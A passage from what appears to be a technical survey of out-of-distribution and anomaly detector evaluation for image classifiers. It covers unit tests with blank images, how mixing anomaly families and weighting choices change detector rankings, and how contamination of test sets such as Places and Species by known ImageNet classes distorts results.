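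The Mahalanobis detector may miss blank images because they activate few features. The resulting feature vector is short and could lie fairly close to many class means. This is the reverse of the argument about distant inputs, where the features keep growing. A detector that does not depend on the vector's length would not have this weakness. Bitterwolf and colleagues did not test this explanation.

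The choice of network can reverse which detector does better. On BiT-m, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet-21K, maximum softmax failed 11 of the 17 unit tests and missed 48% of the Gaussian noise, while Mahalanobis failed none. On a version of EfficientNet pretrained on a different collection, maximum softmax failed none and Mahalanobis failed 15. A detector can do well on both photographs and the unit tests, since Mahalanobis on the vision transformer had the best NINCO average of any combination and passed all 17. But because the results depend on the network as well as the detector, users have to run the tests on the network they plan to use.

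### An average or a pass mark

Averaging noise results with the others can hide a complete failure. Suppose detector A misses 30% of the images in each of 64 photographic classes and every black image, while detector B misses 32% in each class and no black images. Averaged over all 65 sets, A misses 31.1% and B misses 31.5%, so A looks slightly better. Most users would prefer B, because a black frame is a foreseeable fault and the difference on photographs is small.

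The problem is reversed when a benchmark has many noise sets and few photographic ones. Easy noise then raises every detector's average and hides differences between detectors on harder images. In both cases, the ranking depends on how many noise sets the designer happened to include.

Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore leave the unit tests out of their averages and separately report the number of failed tests, which should be zero for a good detector. This suits images that any detector ought to catch, but the count has weaknesses. The tests with black, white, grey and random colours check for closely related flaws, so one flaw can count several times. All 400 black images are identical after resizing, so that test can only give 0% or 100%. Each test is also scored only as a pass or a fail. Maximum softmax on ConvNeXt misses 13.5% of the horizontal stripes, which counts the same as missing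 all of them.

Reporting which tests a detector failed, and its miss rate on each, avoids most of these problems. A user can then ignore a narrow failure on coloured stripes and still reject a detector that accepts black frames. A pass mark is not enough if blank or noisy images are common in use, as with an unreliable camera. A detector that misses 9% of them would pass, but those misses could be most of the anomalies it lets through.

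## How mixing kinds of anomaly changes the ranking

When a test set mixes several families of anomaly, each detector gets a single figure that depends on the proportion of anomalies from each family. Changing the proportions can change which detector ranks first. The size of this effect follows exactly from the definitions for AUROC and the detection rate at 5% false alarms.

### Pooled results as weighted averages

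Let $w_k$ be the mixture weight of family $k$, meaning its share of all the anomalies in the test set. AUROC compares a random anomaly with a random normal input. Drawing a random anomaly from a mixed set amounts to picking family $k$ with probability $w_k$ and then drawing an anomaly from that family. The normal input comes from the same set whichever family comes up. Therefore

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{mix}} = \sum_k w_k \, \text{AUROC}_k, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

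The detection rate behaves in the same way as long as the threshold depends only on normal inputs. Adding or removing anomalies then leaves the threshold where it was. If the detector flags a share $D_k$ of family $k$ at that threshold, it flags

$$D_{\text{mix}} = \sum_k w_k D_k$$

of the mixed set. By these two measures, a mixed test set contains no information that the separate results lack.

It also follows that a detector at least as good as its rival on every family cannot fall behind on any mix of them. The mix matters when each detector leads somewhere. Suppose one detector leads by $a$ points on a family with weight $w$ and trails by $b$ points on the only other family. It is ahead overall when $wa > (1-w)b$, which means

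$$w > \frac{b}{a+b}$$

### A worked crossing

The early-layer detector (ELO) and the Mahalanobis detector show such a split in the comparison by Zhao and colleagues. The figures, repeated from earlier, are percentages for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10.

| Detector | AUROC, TinyImageNet (OOD) | AUROC, CW attack | Detection rate, TinyImageNet | Detection rate, CW attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 90.68 | 96.96 | 46.61 | 86.22 |
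| ELO | 96.45 | 65.27 | 84.73 | 7.39 |

By AUROC, ELO leads by 5.77 points on the OOD images and trails by 31.69 on the attack, so it is ahead overall only if OOD images make up more than 31.69/(5.77 + 31.69), or 84.6%, of the anomalies. By detection rate, it leads by 38.12 points and trails by 78.83, which lowers the threshold to 67.4%. When the share of OOD images is between 67.4% and 84.6%, ELO is better by detection rate but worse by AUROC.

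| OOD share of the anomalies | AUROC, Mahalanobis / ELO | Detection rate, Mahalanobis / ELO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93.8 / 80.9 | 66.4 / 46.1 |
| 75% | 92.3 / 88.7 | 56.5 / 65.4 |
| 90% | 91.3 / 93.3 | 50.6 / 77.0 |

At 75%, a paper reporting only AUROC would recommend Mahalanobis, and one reporting only the detection rate would recommend ELO.

The OOD share above which ELO leads also depends on which attack generates the adversarial inputs. The next table shows this share for different attacks, with TinyImageNet still as the OOD set.

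| Attack | By AUROC | By detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | any share | any share |
| BIM-a | 88.9% | 68.9% |
| BIM-b | 76.1% | 2.9% |
| JSMA | 89.7% | 70.7% |
| CW | 84.6% | 67.4% |

ELO beats Mahalanobis on both FGSM and TinyImageNet, so no mix of the two reverses the order. For BIM-b, the crossing is at 2.9% because both detectors miss nearly all of these attacks at this threshold, so even a small share of OOD images determines the ranking. Knowing that half the anomalies are adversarial is therefore not enough to settle the ranking, because the weights also have to specify the share of each attack.

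These crossings are illustrations, because Zhao and colleagues did not run a pooled test. They also computed each measure separately for each predicted class and averaged the results, weighted by the number of inputs in each class. If those counts include normal inputs as well as anomalies, mixing two families changes the weights, and the formulas above hold only approximately.

### Where the averages break down

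The AUPR formula from McDermott and colleagues divides each false alarm rate by the share of all inputs above the threshold. On a mixed set, that share includes anomalies from every family, so how well a detector appears to do on one family depends on where it ranks the others. AUPR on the mixed set is therefore not the average of the separate AUPRs.

Suppose each of three test sets has ten normal inputs and four anomalies. Detectors C and D both score every noise image above every normal input. On images from unknown classes, C scores half above all ten normal inputs and the other half below six of the normal inputs. D scores every unknown-class image below exactly one normal input.

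| Anomalies in the test set | Normal inputs above each anomaly, C | AUPR, C | Normal inputs above each anomaly, D | AUPR, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four noise images | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.000 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.000 |
| Four images of unknown classes | 0, 0, 6, 6 | 0.683 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.679 |
| Two of each | 0, 0, 0, 6 | 0.850 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.888 |

C ties with D on noise and scores slightly higher on unknown classes, but it scores lower than D on the mixture. D ranks one normal input highly, which lowers its precision a lot when that input is at the top of the list and much less when two noise images rank above it. All three sets have the same proportion of anomalies, so prevalence does not explain the reversal.

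McDermott and colleagues found a related problem when groups have different rates of positives. In one simulation, 5% of one group and 1% of the other were positive, and an optimiser repeatedly made small changes to the ranking that raised the overall AUPR. The group with more positives benefited, while AUROC within the other group fell. When the changes were chosen to raise overall AUROC instead, both groups improved. Choosing detectors by pooled AUPR carries a similar risk, because AUPR gives more weight to improvements near the top of the ranking, where easily detected anomalies already are.

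The false alarm rate needed to catch 95% of anomalies also differs from the weighted average of the rates for each kind, but here the reason is that the threshold depends on the mix. Suppose a detector scores all noise above every normal input and all attacked images below every normal input. It can catch 95% of the noise with no false alarms, but it has to flag every normal input to catch 95% of the attacks. If attacks are 4% of the anomalies, the detector can reach 95% by catching noise alone, so the pooled rate is 0%, while the weighted average is 4%. If attacks are 6%, it has to catch some of them, so the pooled rate jumps to 100%, while the weighted average is only 6%.

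AUROC itself stops being an average of family results when the normal inputs also differ between families. This happens under error detection, where each kind of corruption supplies both anomalies and normal inputs. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions*, as a 2025 paper on localized model diagnostics is titled, notes that inconsistent rankings between groups can lower the overall AUROC even when each group does well internally. The general formula, which *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) gives for two groups, adds comparisons across groups:

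$$\text{AUROC} = \sum_g \sum_h p_g \, n_h \, A_{gh}$$

Here $p_g$ is the share of anomalies that come from group $g$, $n_h$ is the share of normal inputs that come from group $h$, and $A_{gh}$ is the probability that an anomaly from $g$ scores higher than a normal input from $h$. If all normal inputs come from one group, the formula reduces to the weighted average.

Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, give an example in which the cross-group terms reverse a comparison between two scores. There are three groups, and half the inputs in each are errors. The first score ranks every error above every right answer in the same group, so its AUROC is 1 within each group. It also ranks everything in group 3 above everything in group 2, and everything in group 2 above everything in group 1. Errors from group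 1 therefore rank above right answers from group 1 only, errors from group 2 above those from groups 1 and 2, and errors from group 3 above those from all three. That is six of the nine pairings of groups, which gives an AUROC of 0.667 when the groups are equal in size. The second score has an AUROC of 0.708 on every mix, which is lower than the first score's within each group and on every mix of two groups, but higher on the equal mix of three.

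In their real data, the problem seems less common for corrupted images than for language models. They compared confidence scores for detecting a ResNet-50's errors on corrupted ImageNet photographs, grouped into four families of corruption. In 15 of 18 comparisons, the same score won in every family on one part of the data. All 15 winners stayed ahead on the held-out part for every possible mix of the families. When they used 15 corruption types as the groups instead, the same score won on every type in 14 comparisons. Ten of these leads held for all mixes, one reversed by at least 0.05 for some mix, and three remained unresolved.

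Movahhedrad and colleagues compared all 595 pairs of 35 uncertainty scores for a language model answering questions from four collections. In 66 of these comparisons, one score beat the other on every collection but lost on some mix of them. The reversals disappeared after the researchers converted the scores to have the same distribution on each collection. This conversion can discard useful information, however, because one collection may contain more errors than another.

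These formulas all assume that a detector's scores stay fixed when the mix changes. Many detectors for tabular data learn from unlabelled data that already contain anomalies, so their scores change with the mix. In *ADBench*, a benchmark by Han, Hu and colleagues (2022), copying each anomaly until it appeared six times reduced the AUROC of such detectors by a median of 16%. The scores of a post-hoc detector fitted only to normal images do stay fixed.

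### Weights set by accident

Designers of mixed test sets seldom choose deliberately how much weight each kind of anomaly gets. *Combine and Conquer* (2024) describes the usual construction, which adds images from other collections to the normal test images. If the designer pools all the images, the weight of each kind depends on the sizes of collections that were built for other purposes.

Zhao and colleagues' results show how much the mix of anomalies can affect the ranking. Their anomaly sets for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 include SVHN (house numbers), TinyImageNet and the CW attack. The SVHN test set has 26,032 images, and this example assumes that the other two sets have 10,000 each. An evaluator combining the three can give equal weight to each family of anomalies, each dataset or each image.

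| What counts equally | OOD share | AUROC, Mahalanobis / ELO | Detection rate, Mahalanobis / ELO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each family | 50.0% | 92.5 / 81.0 | 60.6 / 46.7 |
| Each dataset | 66.7% | 91.1 / 86.3 | 52.0 / 59.9 |
| Each image | 78.3% | 89.1 / 90.1 | 42.0 / 69.5 |

Mahalanobis wins on both measures when each anomaly family has equal weight, and ELO wins on both when each image has equal weight. When each dataset has equal weight, the winner depends on the measure. Calling any of these figures "the average" without giving the weights therefore omits the choice that determined the ranking.

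Weighting each dataset equally is common, and it can be just as arbitrary. Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes (2023), in *Unsupervised anomaly detection algorithms on real-world data*, compared 32 detectors on tabular data and divided 49 datasets into 12 with "local" anomalies and 37 with "global" ones. A local anomaly lies in a sparser area than its neighbours, while a global anomaly lies in an area that is sparse relative to the whole dataset. Extended isolation forest, which scores points by how few random cuts separate them from the rest, had a mean AUROC of 0.824 on the global datasets and about 0.61 on the local ones. The kNN detector, which uses the distance to a point's nearest neighbours, had 0.774 on the global datasets and 0.740 on the local ones.

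Extended isolation forest had the highest mean over all 49 datasets, at 0.773, against 0.766 for kNN. If three of the global datasets had been local, and each detector's average on each kind had stayed the same, kNN would have ranked above it. The mix of 37 global and 12 local datasets was not chosen to estimate how often each kind of anomaly occurs in use.

Separate averages for each group reveal the problem. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (2024), for instance, reports separate results for unknown classes near the known ones and for those far from them, along with an overall average. A reader who expects mostly near classes can ignore the overall average.

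### Four ways to summarise the families

A **weighted mean** suits a user who can estimate the future mix and cares about total performance over many inputs. The estimate can be uncertain, because AUROC and the detection rate are linear in the weights. For example, a user who considers 60% and 90% OOD images equally likely can calculate the expected result at 75%. Equal weights imply that every family is expected to be equally common, which people rarely believe on reflection.

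The result on the **worst family** is the lowest that any mix of the tested families can produce. It is the right summary when an attacker chooses the mix. It is less useful for accidental anomalies, because it ignores all the other families. It also depends on which families the benchmark contains. If the VGG-16 example includes BIM-b, the worst detection rate is 2.3% for Mahalanobis and 1.2% for ELO, so the comparison depends on an attack that both detectors almost always miss. When test sets are small, the lowest of several uncertain results also tends to be low partly by chance.

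A user who knows the mix of anomalies only roughly can instead take the worst result over a plausible range of mixes. Suppose OOD images make up between 60% and 90% of the anomalies and CW attacks make up the rest. The lowest detection rate for Mahalanobis is then 50.6%, when 90% are OOD images, and the lowest for ELO is 53.8%, when 60% are. ELO is the safer choice over this range, although its detection rate on its worst family is far lower than Mahalanobis's rate on its own worst family. Movahhedrad and colleagues warn that the range needs a justification from outside the test, because picking it after seeing the results changes what the comparison means.

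A **Pareto comparison** requires no assumption about the mix of anomalies. One detector dominates another if it is at least as good on every family and better on at least one. Zhao and colleagues' method dominates ELO on TinyImageNet and CW, with AUROCs of 97.54% and 96.53% and detection rates of 85.61% and 81.18%. It does not dominate Mahalanobis, which is slightly better on CW. But its overall AUROC is higher than Mahalanobis's once OOD images exceed 5.9% of the anomalies, and its overall detection rate is higher once they exceed 11.4%, so a user would need an unusual mix to prefer Mahalanobis.

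A Pareto comparison often leaves several detectors undominated, and some of them may not be the best for any mix of anomalies. Suppose detector A catches 90% of one family of anomalies and 10% of another, B catches 10% and 90%, and C catches 45% of each. None dominates another. On an equal mix, A and B each catch 50% and C catches 45%. On any other mix, either A or B catches more than 50%. C therefore never has the highest weighted mean, but its catch rate on its worst family is 45%, compared with 10% for A and B.

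**Expected cost** takes account of the consequences of errors as well as their frequency. Let $\rho$ be the share of all inputs that are anomalies, $F$ the false alarm rate, $c_F$ the cost of a false alarm and $c_k$ the cost of missing an anomaly from family $k$. The expected cost per input is

$$\text{cost} = (1-\rho)\,c_F\,F + \rho \sum_k w_k\, c_k\,(1-D_k)$$

At a fixed false alarm rate, the first term is the same for every detector, so the ranking depends on the products $w_k c_k$. A rare family can count for more than a common one if missing it is harmful enough. At 75% OOD images, ELO has the higher detection rate, but Mahalanobis is the better choice if missing an attack is more than about 1.45 times as harmful as missing an OOD image.

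For example, suppose 1% of 100,000 inputs are anomalies, with 750 OOD images and 250 CW attacks. Each false alarm carries a penalty of 1, each missed OOD image 10 and each missed attack 50. Either detector raises 4,950 false alarms, and the total penalty is about 10,700 for Mahalanobis and 17,700 for ELO, compared with 20,000 for no detector. If only 0.1% of inputs were anomalies, the penalty for no detector would be 2,000, much less than the penalty for either detector's false alarms alone. The weighted mean and the worst-family score can't be used to tell whether a detector is better than none, because neither includes the overall rate of anomalies.

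A full comparison that weighs errors by the harm they do would also let each detector use its own best threshold, which requires its whole ROC curve rather than one published point. The harm is often hard to estimate, particularly for attacks nobody has seen yet, but a rough ratio between the harms of two kinds of miss may be enough to show which detector is better for a given user.

### Evaluation by scenario

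Röchner, Klüttermann and colleagues (2025), in *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection*, argue that researchers should compare detectors within scenarios instead of looking for the best one over a broad collection of datasets. Each scenario groups applications that make similar technical demands.

Their scenarios are defined by structural properties that constrain the choice of detector, such as the type and rate of anomalies, the type of data, the available labels, the time allowed for processing, and whether false alarms or misses matter more. Applications from different fields can share a scenario, as fraud detection and network intrusion detection can, because in both somebody deliberately hides the anomalies among ordinary records and investigating alarms is expensive. To limit the number of scenarios, each must cover a minimum number of applications, and scenarios in which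 detectors perform indistinguishably could be merged.

To argue against relying on broad averages, Röchner and colleagues built a deliberately crude detector called Quantiles. For each row of a table, it counts the features below the 5th percentile or above the 95th percentile of the training data. On the ADBench datasets, it had the second-best average rank of five detectors, ahead of three established methods. Its results did not differ significantly from those of any of the others, though this does not show that the five are equally good, since a test can miss a real difference. Yet Quantiles cannot detect a point in the empty middle of a ring of normal points, because each coordinate of that point is ordinary. Its average rank hides this basic failure, and is therefore a poor guide for anyone whose anomalies look like that.

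The best detector appears to depend on the type of anomaly. Han and colleagues found that no unsupervised detector was significantly better than all the others across their 57 datasets. But when they replaced the original anomalies with generated ones of a known type, some detectors clearly outperformed the rest. The local outlier factor, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, was best on local anomalies, and kNN was best on global ones. Bouman and colleagues found that kNN was best on their local datasets and extended isolation forest was best on their global ones.

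The two studies agree that the type of anomaly matters but disagree about where kNN excels, perhaps partly because they identified types differently. Bouman and colleagues grouped datasets by which detectors did well on them, then compared the detectors within each group, so some difference between the groups was bound to appear. However, two datasets that earlier researchers had built to contain local and global anomalies did land in the expected groups, which supports the group labels. Han and colleagues avoided the circularity by generating the anomalies, but a generated local anomaly may be easier or harder to detect than a real one. Both studies used tabular data, so their rankings are weak evidence about detectors attached to image classifiers.

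Scenarios reduce the need to weight types of anomaly, but don't remove it. A hospital mainly concerned about blank scans and unfamiliar devices can leave attacks out of the comparison, but it still has to decide how much each of the two concerns matters. Röchner and colleagues suggest combining detectors when a scenario contains several types of anomaly, but choosing among the combinations also requires weights. And scenarios defined by type of anomaly are of little help to a user who worries mainly about types nobody has thought of.

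### The case for one number

Röchner and colleagues also present the opposing view. A shared collection of datasets lets researchers compare methods across fields, which would be hard with many small benchmarks. Having more measures also makes it easier for developers to find one on which their new detector performs best. A few standard measures may suit no application perfectly, but developers cannot tailor them to their own method. They reply that the measure should depend on the scenario, not the detector, and that researchers would agree on it in advance for each scenario. Such agreement would answer the objection, but researchers have not reached it yet.

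A single number has practical advantages too. Somebody choosing a default detector for a software library has to pick one without knowing the mix of anomalies each user will face. Automated tuning needs a single quantity to maximise. An average over many families also varies less between samples of test images than the result on the worst family.

These are good reasons to have a leaderboard if its designers choose the weights in advance and publish them, but weak reasons to omit the results for each family, which take up only a few extra columns. With AUROCs and detection rates for each family, readers can apply their own weights and costs without rerunning the detectors, though for AUPR they would need the raw scores.

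## Normal objects inside anomaly test sets

A test set can also mix anomalies with normal inputs, usually because images labelled as unknown classes mistakenly include objects that the network has learned to recognise. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked twelve test sets used with ImageNet classifiers and found such images in all of them. They used the definition that most evaluations assume, in which an image is OOD only if it contains none of the network's classes, even in the background.

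### How known classes get in

Bitterwolf and colleagues distinguish two kinds of contamination. In categorical contamination, a whole class in the source collection overlaps with one of the network's classes. For example, Places, a test set of scenes, includes the class "hayfield", while ImageNet has the class "hay". Fungi are the largest group in Species, a test set of living things, and ImageNet has the class "mushroom". In incidental contamination, the source class is not one of the network's classes, but a photograph also shows an object that belongs to one of them, such as a plane in the sky or a plate beside a table knife.

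Comparing lists of class names reveals many categorical overlaps, but not all of them. Several test sets take their unknown classes from ImageNet-21K, which includes the thousand classes of standard ImageNet. Both collections use classes from WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a tree. "Police dog" is neither above nor below any other dog class in this tree, so a check of the tree finds no overlap. Yet most of its images show German shepherds, an ImageNet class. Class lists also omit incidental objects, so somebody has to look at the images to find them.

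Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each test set. The last two columns of the table show what a perfect detector would score, under an assumption explained below.

| Test set | Images showing a known class | Miss rate of a perfect detector | AUROC of a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 56.5% | 0.70 |
| Species | 57.0% | 54.2% | 0.72 |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB), easy | 53.4% | 50.7% | 0.73 |
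| SSB, hard | 41.6% | 39.5% | 0.79 |
| COOD | 38.2% | 36.3% | 0.81 |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% | 30.5% | 0.84 |
| 360OpenSetClasses | 26.9% | 25.6% | 0.87 |
| Textures | 25.6% | 24.3% | 0.87 |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 19.2% | 0.90 |
| Textures without four overlapping classes | 20.0% | 19.0% | 0.90 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 4.7% | 0.98 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 2.4% | 0.99 |

With samples of this size, the figure for Places could be off by about five percentage points, and the figure for iNaturalist plants by less than two. The percentages also leave out unclear images, which were most common in the Places sample, at 6.7%. Counting them all as anomalies would lower the Places figure to about 55%, and counting them all as normal would raise it to about 62%, so more than half of that test set is mislabelled either way.

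### What contamination does to the measures

Let $p$ be the share of normal images in a set labelled anomalous, and suppose they get the same range of scores as other normal images. They then act like one more family in the mix, with a detection rate of 5% and an AUROC of 0.5. Averaging over the families, a detector with a detection rate of $D$ and an AUROC of $A$ on the real anomalies gets

$$D_{\text{measured}} = (1-p)\,D + 0.05\,p, \qquad \text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = (1-p)\,A + \frac{p}{2}$$

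A perfect detector has $D = A = 1$, so its measured miss rate is $0.95p$ and its measured AUROC is $1 - p/2$. For Places, these are 56.5% and 0.70. Contamination also multiplies the measured difference between any two detectors by $1-p$. A lead of 10 points on the real anomalies shrinks to about 4 points on Places, which is easy to dismiss as noise.

Removing the normal images is much more reliable than correcting for them. A reader who knows $p$ can in principle solve for the true detection rate, but the answer is unstable when $p$ is large. For example, if a detector has a miss rate of 60% on Places and $p$ is 59.5%, its miss rate on the real anomalies would be 8.6%, but this ranges from 2% to 16% depending on how the unclear images are counted.

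The assumption about their scores often fails. Let $u$ be the probability that a contaminating image scores higher than a random normal image. If a detector ranks every real anomaly above every normal image, its measured AUROC is

$$1 - p\,(1-u)$$

This equals $1 - p/2$ only when $u$ is 0.5. If the known object is small or partly hidden, the network may not recognise it, so the image gets a high anomaly score and $u$ rises. The measured result is then better than $1 - p/2$. The opposite can happen in ImageNet-O, whose designers selected images that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence. This selection tends to favour images that really do contain a known class, and those may get lower anomaly scores than the average normal image.

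### Why better networks lose more

Contamination penalises a network for recognising known objects. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a photograph of an almost empty desert road with a pole beside it. A vision transformer recognised the pole, which is an ImageNet class, and was confident enough for the maximum softmax detector to accept the image. The test counted this as a miss. A weaker ResNet-50 recognised nothing and had low confidence, so the detector raised an alarm, which the test counted as correct. In another photograph, of a flying fox (a large bat) in front of some oranges, the transformer recognised the oranges. The ResNet-50 guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, and the test counted the resulting alarm as correct.

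Contamination can reverse a ranking. Suppose a strong network's detector misses 20% of real anomalies and accepts 90% of contaminating images, while a weak network's detector misses 30% and accepts 50%. On Species, the strong network would have a measured miss rate of 60% and the weak one 41%. The strong network's miss rate is 10 points lower on real anomalies but appears 40 points higher on contaminating images, so the order reverses once more than 10/(10 + 40), or 20%, of the test set is contaminated. Eight of the twelve test sets are clearly above that level.

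When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminating images from Species, the miss rate on a vision transformer fell by 25.6 points for maximum softmax and by 33.2 for Mahalanobis. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points. The formulas predict a larger drop for the better detector, and Mahalanobis had the larger drop on both datasets. If both detectors accepted the same share of the contaminating images in Species, the 7.6-point difference between their drops implies that Mahalanobis's miss rate was about 13 points lower on real anomalies, but less than 6 points lower on the original test set. For one strong detector, more than 85% of the apparent misses on Species contained a known class.

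The argument about fairness assumes that a known object in the background makes an image normal. A user who wants to know which animal a photograph shows would probably prefer an alarm for the flying fox, even if the network has correctly identified the oranges. BROAD applies nearly the opposite rule to its family of images with several labels, treating a photograph of two known objects as anomalous because no single answer is adequate. Categorical contamination is an error under either rule, because a hayfield is a correct example of hay, but incidental contamination is an error only if the detector should accept any image containing a known object. The survey's percentages combine both kinds, so they may overstate the problem for a user who cares only about the main subject.

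### A test set checked by hand

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), the dataset used for the photograph results quoted earlier, which they intended as a clean test set. They chose each of its 64 classes after checking dictionary definitions, WordNet and biological classifications, then inspected every image themselves. They removed any image in which a known object was even partly visible, along with unclear cases and photographs that did not show the named subject, such as those showing only an animal's tracks. This left 5,879 images. Of the classes, 35 are species, and the rest came from food photographs, objects in a nursing home, scenes and other sources.

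Bitterwolf and colleagues interpreted ImageNet's class names broadly. For example, one class is called both "orangutan" and *Pongo pygmaeus*, the Latin name of the Bornean species. A Sumatran orangutan fits only the first name, but they would still exclude it from an anomaly test set, because a network that calls it an orangutan has not made a mistake.

A thousand classes are hard to keep in mind, so the inspectors saw the five that a vision transformer ranked most likely for each image. This could introduce a small bias. The transformer probably also failed to recognise any known objects the inspectors overlooked, so the remaining contamination would penalise it less than a network that recognised them.

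Results for single classes are easier to interpret on a clean test set, because the detector's misses are real failures. The Mahalanobis detector on a vision transformer, the best combination on NINCO, missed 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which the network often took for sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which it confused with bagels. A transformer trained to recognise the classes of ImageNet-21K identified 92% of the fur seals correctly, so it is possible to tell them apart.

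Detectors rank differently on NINCO than on the older test sets. On the same transformer, ViM was best on the older sets and Mahalanobis was best on NINCO, while relative Mahalanobis rose from sixth to second. NINCO has different classes as well as cleaner images, so contamination may not explain the whole difference. Bitterwolf and colleagues also cleaned samples from eleven older sets and released the 2,715 images that remained. Results varied between those samples, but the overall conclusions about detectors and networks were similar to those on NINCO.

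### Contaminated sets in a standard benchmark

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) covers 40 methods under common conditions. Its ImageNet tests have a "near" group of difficult anomalies, consisting of NINCO and the hard SSB set, and an easier "far" group, consisting of iNaturalist plants, Textures and OpenImage-O. The benchmark includes one very clean photographic set and others that Bitterwolf and colleagues found heavily contaminated.

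For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues sorted test sets into near and far groups by how well detectors performed on them. Contamination lowers performance, so it can put a test set in the near group even if its real anomalies are easy to detect. By the formula above, a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only 0.79 on the hard SSB set and an average of 0.90 over the near group. The best average that Zhang and colleagues report for that group is 0.82. They note that progress has been slower on near anomalies than on far ones. They suggest this is because near anomalies are harder and earlier research concentrated on the far sets. Contamination could also be part of the explanation.

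The far group tests the formula's assumption. Under the formula, a perfect detector would average 0.945 on these sets, but the best average in the benchmark is 0.96. The known objects in these sets must therefore score as more anomalous than ordinary ImageNet photographs, at least with that detector. This is plausible for Textures, where a zebra may appear only as a pattern of stripes. So the values in the table are estimates, and a detector can exceed them by failing to recognise known objects.

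### Differences besides the one being tested

A test set can also give misleading results when its images contain no known classes. If the anomalies come from a different source than the normal images, a detector may respond to differences in camera, compression or framing instead of the unknown class.

BROAD's multi-label photographs have this problem because they come from COCO, while the normal images come from ImageNet. Guille-Escuret and colleagues therefore built a control set of 2,000 COCO photographs that each contain only one of the 17 selected classes, not counting people. The table gives AUROCs in percent on the two sets, with the vision transformer first and ResNet-50 second.

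| Detector | Several known classes | One known class (control) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 71.9 / 67.5 | 53.2 / 53.3 |
| Maximum logit | 71.6 / 62.8 | 56.2 / 53.3 |
| ODIN | 70.8 / 64.5 | 55.3 / 53.7 |
| Mahalanobis, first block of layers | 63.4 / 36.8 | 61.4 / 48.5 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 63.4 / 38.9 | 58.3 / 51.0 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers averaged | 26.1 / 30.0 | 46.7 / 47.1 |

Most of these detectors were close to chance on the control set, but on the transformer, the first-block Mahalanobis detector scored almost as well there as on the multi-label images, where it reached 63.4%. It was probably responding to some difference between COCO and ImageNet photographs. Without the control set, it would have seemed as good at detecting multi-label images as the last-layer version.

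The control is also flawed, because Guille-Escuret and colleagues matched COCO and ImageNet classes by name. One of the 17 matches is "kite", which means the toy in COCO and the bird of prey in ImageNet. Photographs of toy kites therefore show an unknown class, and they could make up as much as 8% of the control set. A detector that scored all of them as more anomalous than every normal image would gain about four points of AUROC, which is enough to explain the 53% scores. The source of the photographs may therefore affect maximum softmax even less than the control suggests.

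How images are selected can matter as much as where they come from. On average over BROAD's unknown classes, the last-layer Mahalanobis detector beat maximum softmax on ResNet-50. But one of the three test sets is ImageNet-O, whose images were chosen because a similar network was confident about them. On that set, maximum softmax has an AUROC of 28.6% and Mahalanobis 84.5%. The order reverses on the other two sets, where maximum softmax averages 86.6% and Mahalanobis 66.3%. Contamination alone can't explain the 28.6%, because even if every contaminating image scored below every normal one, the AUROC on the remaining 80% of images would be at most 36%. Most of the difference therefore comes from selecting images against a network's confidence, which makes ImageNet-O partly a test of resistance to a particular kind of attack.

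OpenOOD v1.5 leaves out the resized versions of LSUN and TinyImageNet that Liang and colleagues introduced, because visible artefacts make those images trivial to detect. This supports the suspicion that the early-layer detector did well on shrunken photographs partly because they had been shrunk.

Taking the unknown classes from the same source as the normal images avoids such differences, and Zhang and colleagues include at least one set of this kind in each near group. For ImageNet, however, that source is ImageNet-21K, and the five sets that Bitterwolf and colleagues traced to it contain between 20% and 53% normal images. Reducing differences in source therefore tends to let in more normal images, and vice versa. NINCO has the opposite weakness, because many of its photographs come from iNaturalist and may differ in style from ImageNet's. A control set of iNaturalist photographs of species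 that are in ImageNet would show whether a detector was responding to the style.

### Counting changed images as normal

OpenOOD v1.5 handles changes of style by adding changed images of known classes to the normal side of the test. Zhang and colleagues call this full-spectrum detection, and contrast it with the standard setting, where all normal images come from the original ImageNet test data. The anomalies are the same in both settings. The additional normal images come from three collections:

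- ImageNet-C contains corrupted photographs. The benchmark samples 10,000 of them, spread evenly over 15 kinds of corruption and five strengths.
- ImageNet-R shows 200 of the ImageNet classes in other styles.
- ImageNet-V2 contains newly collected photographs of the same thousand classes.

A detector that responds to style gets no benefit from it here, because it also raises alarms on the restyled normal images. If a share $q$ of the normal images are changed ones, the AUROC is

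$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{full}} = (1-q)\,A_{\text{original}} + q\,A_{\text{changed}}$$

where the two terms compare the anomalies with the original and the changed normal images. If a detector has an AUROC of 0.90 against the original images and 0.60 against the changed ones, and there are equal numbers of each, the result is 0.75. The detection rate at 5% false alarms does not average in this way, because the changed images also move the threshold. If they score higher than the original ones, the threshold has to rise to keep false alarms at 5%, and the detector catches fewer anomalies.

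Zhang and colleagues describe full-spectrum detection as a significant challenge for all current approaches, and BROAD's results suggest a reason. On ResNet-50, the energy detector separated noisy photographs from clean ones with an AUROC of 97.9%, and unknown plants from clean photographs with 90.6%. It would therefore probably rank many noisy photographs of known objects as more anomalous than the plants. Detecting the noise raises its score on BROAD but lowers it in the full-spectrum setting, where noisy photographs of known objects count as normal.

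The full-spectrum setting suits a system whose classifier works well on changed images, because an alarm on a blurred photograph of a dog would then only waste someone's time. It is less suitable when the classifier fails on such images, as ResNet-50 did on most of BROAD's noisy photographs. OpenOOD's corruptions are milder on average than BROAD's, however, because they cover all five strengths.

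## Adversarial inputs: fixed attacks and attackers who respond

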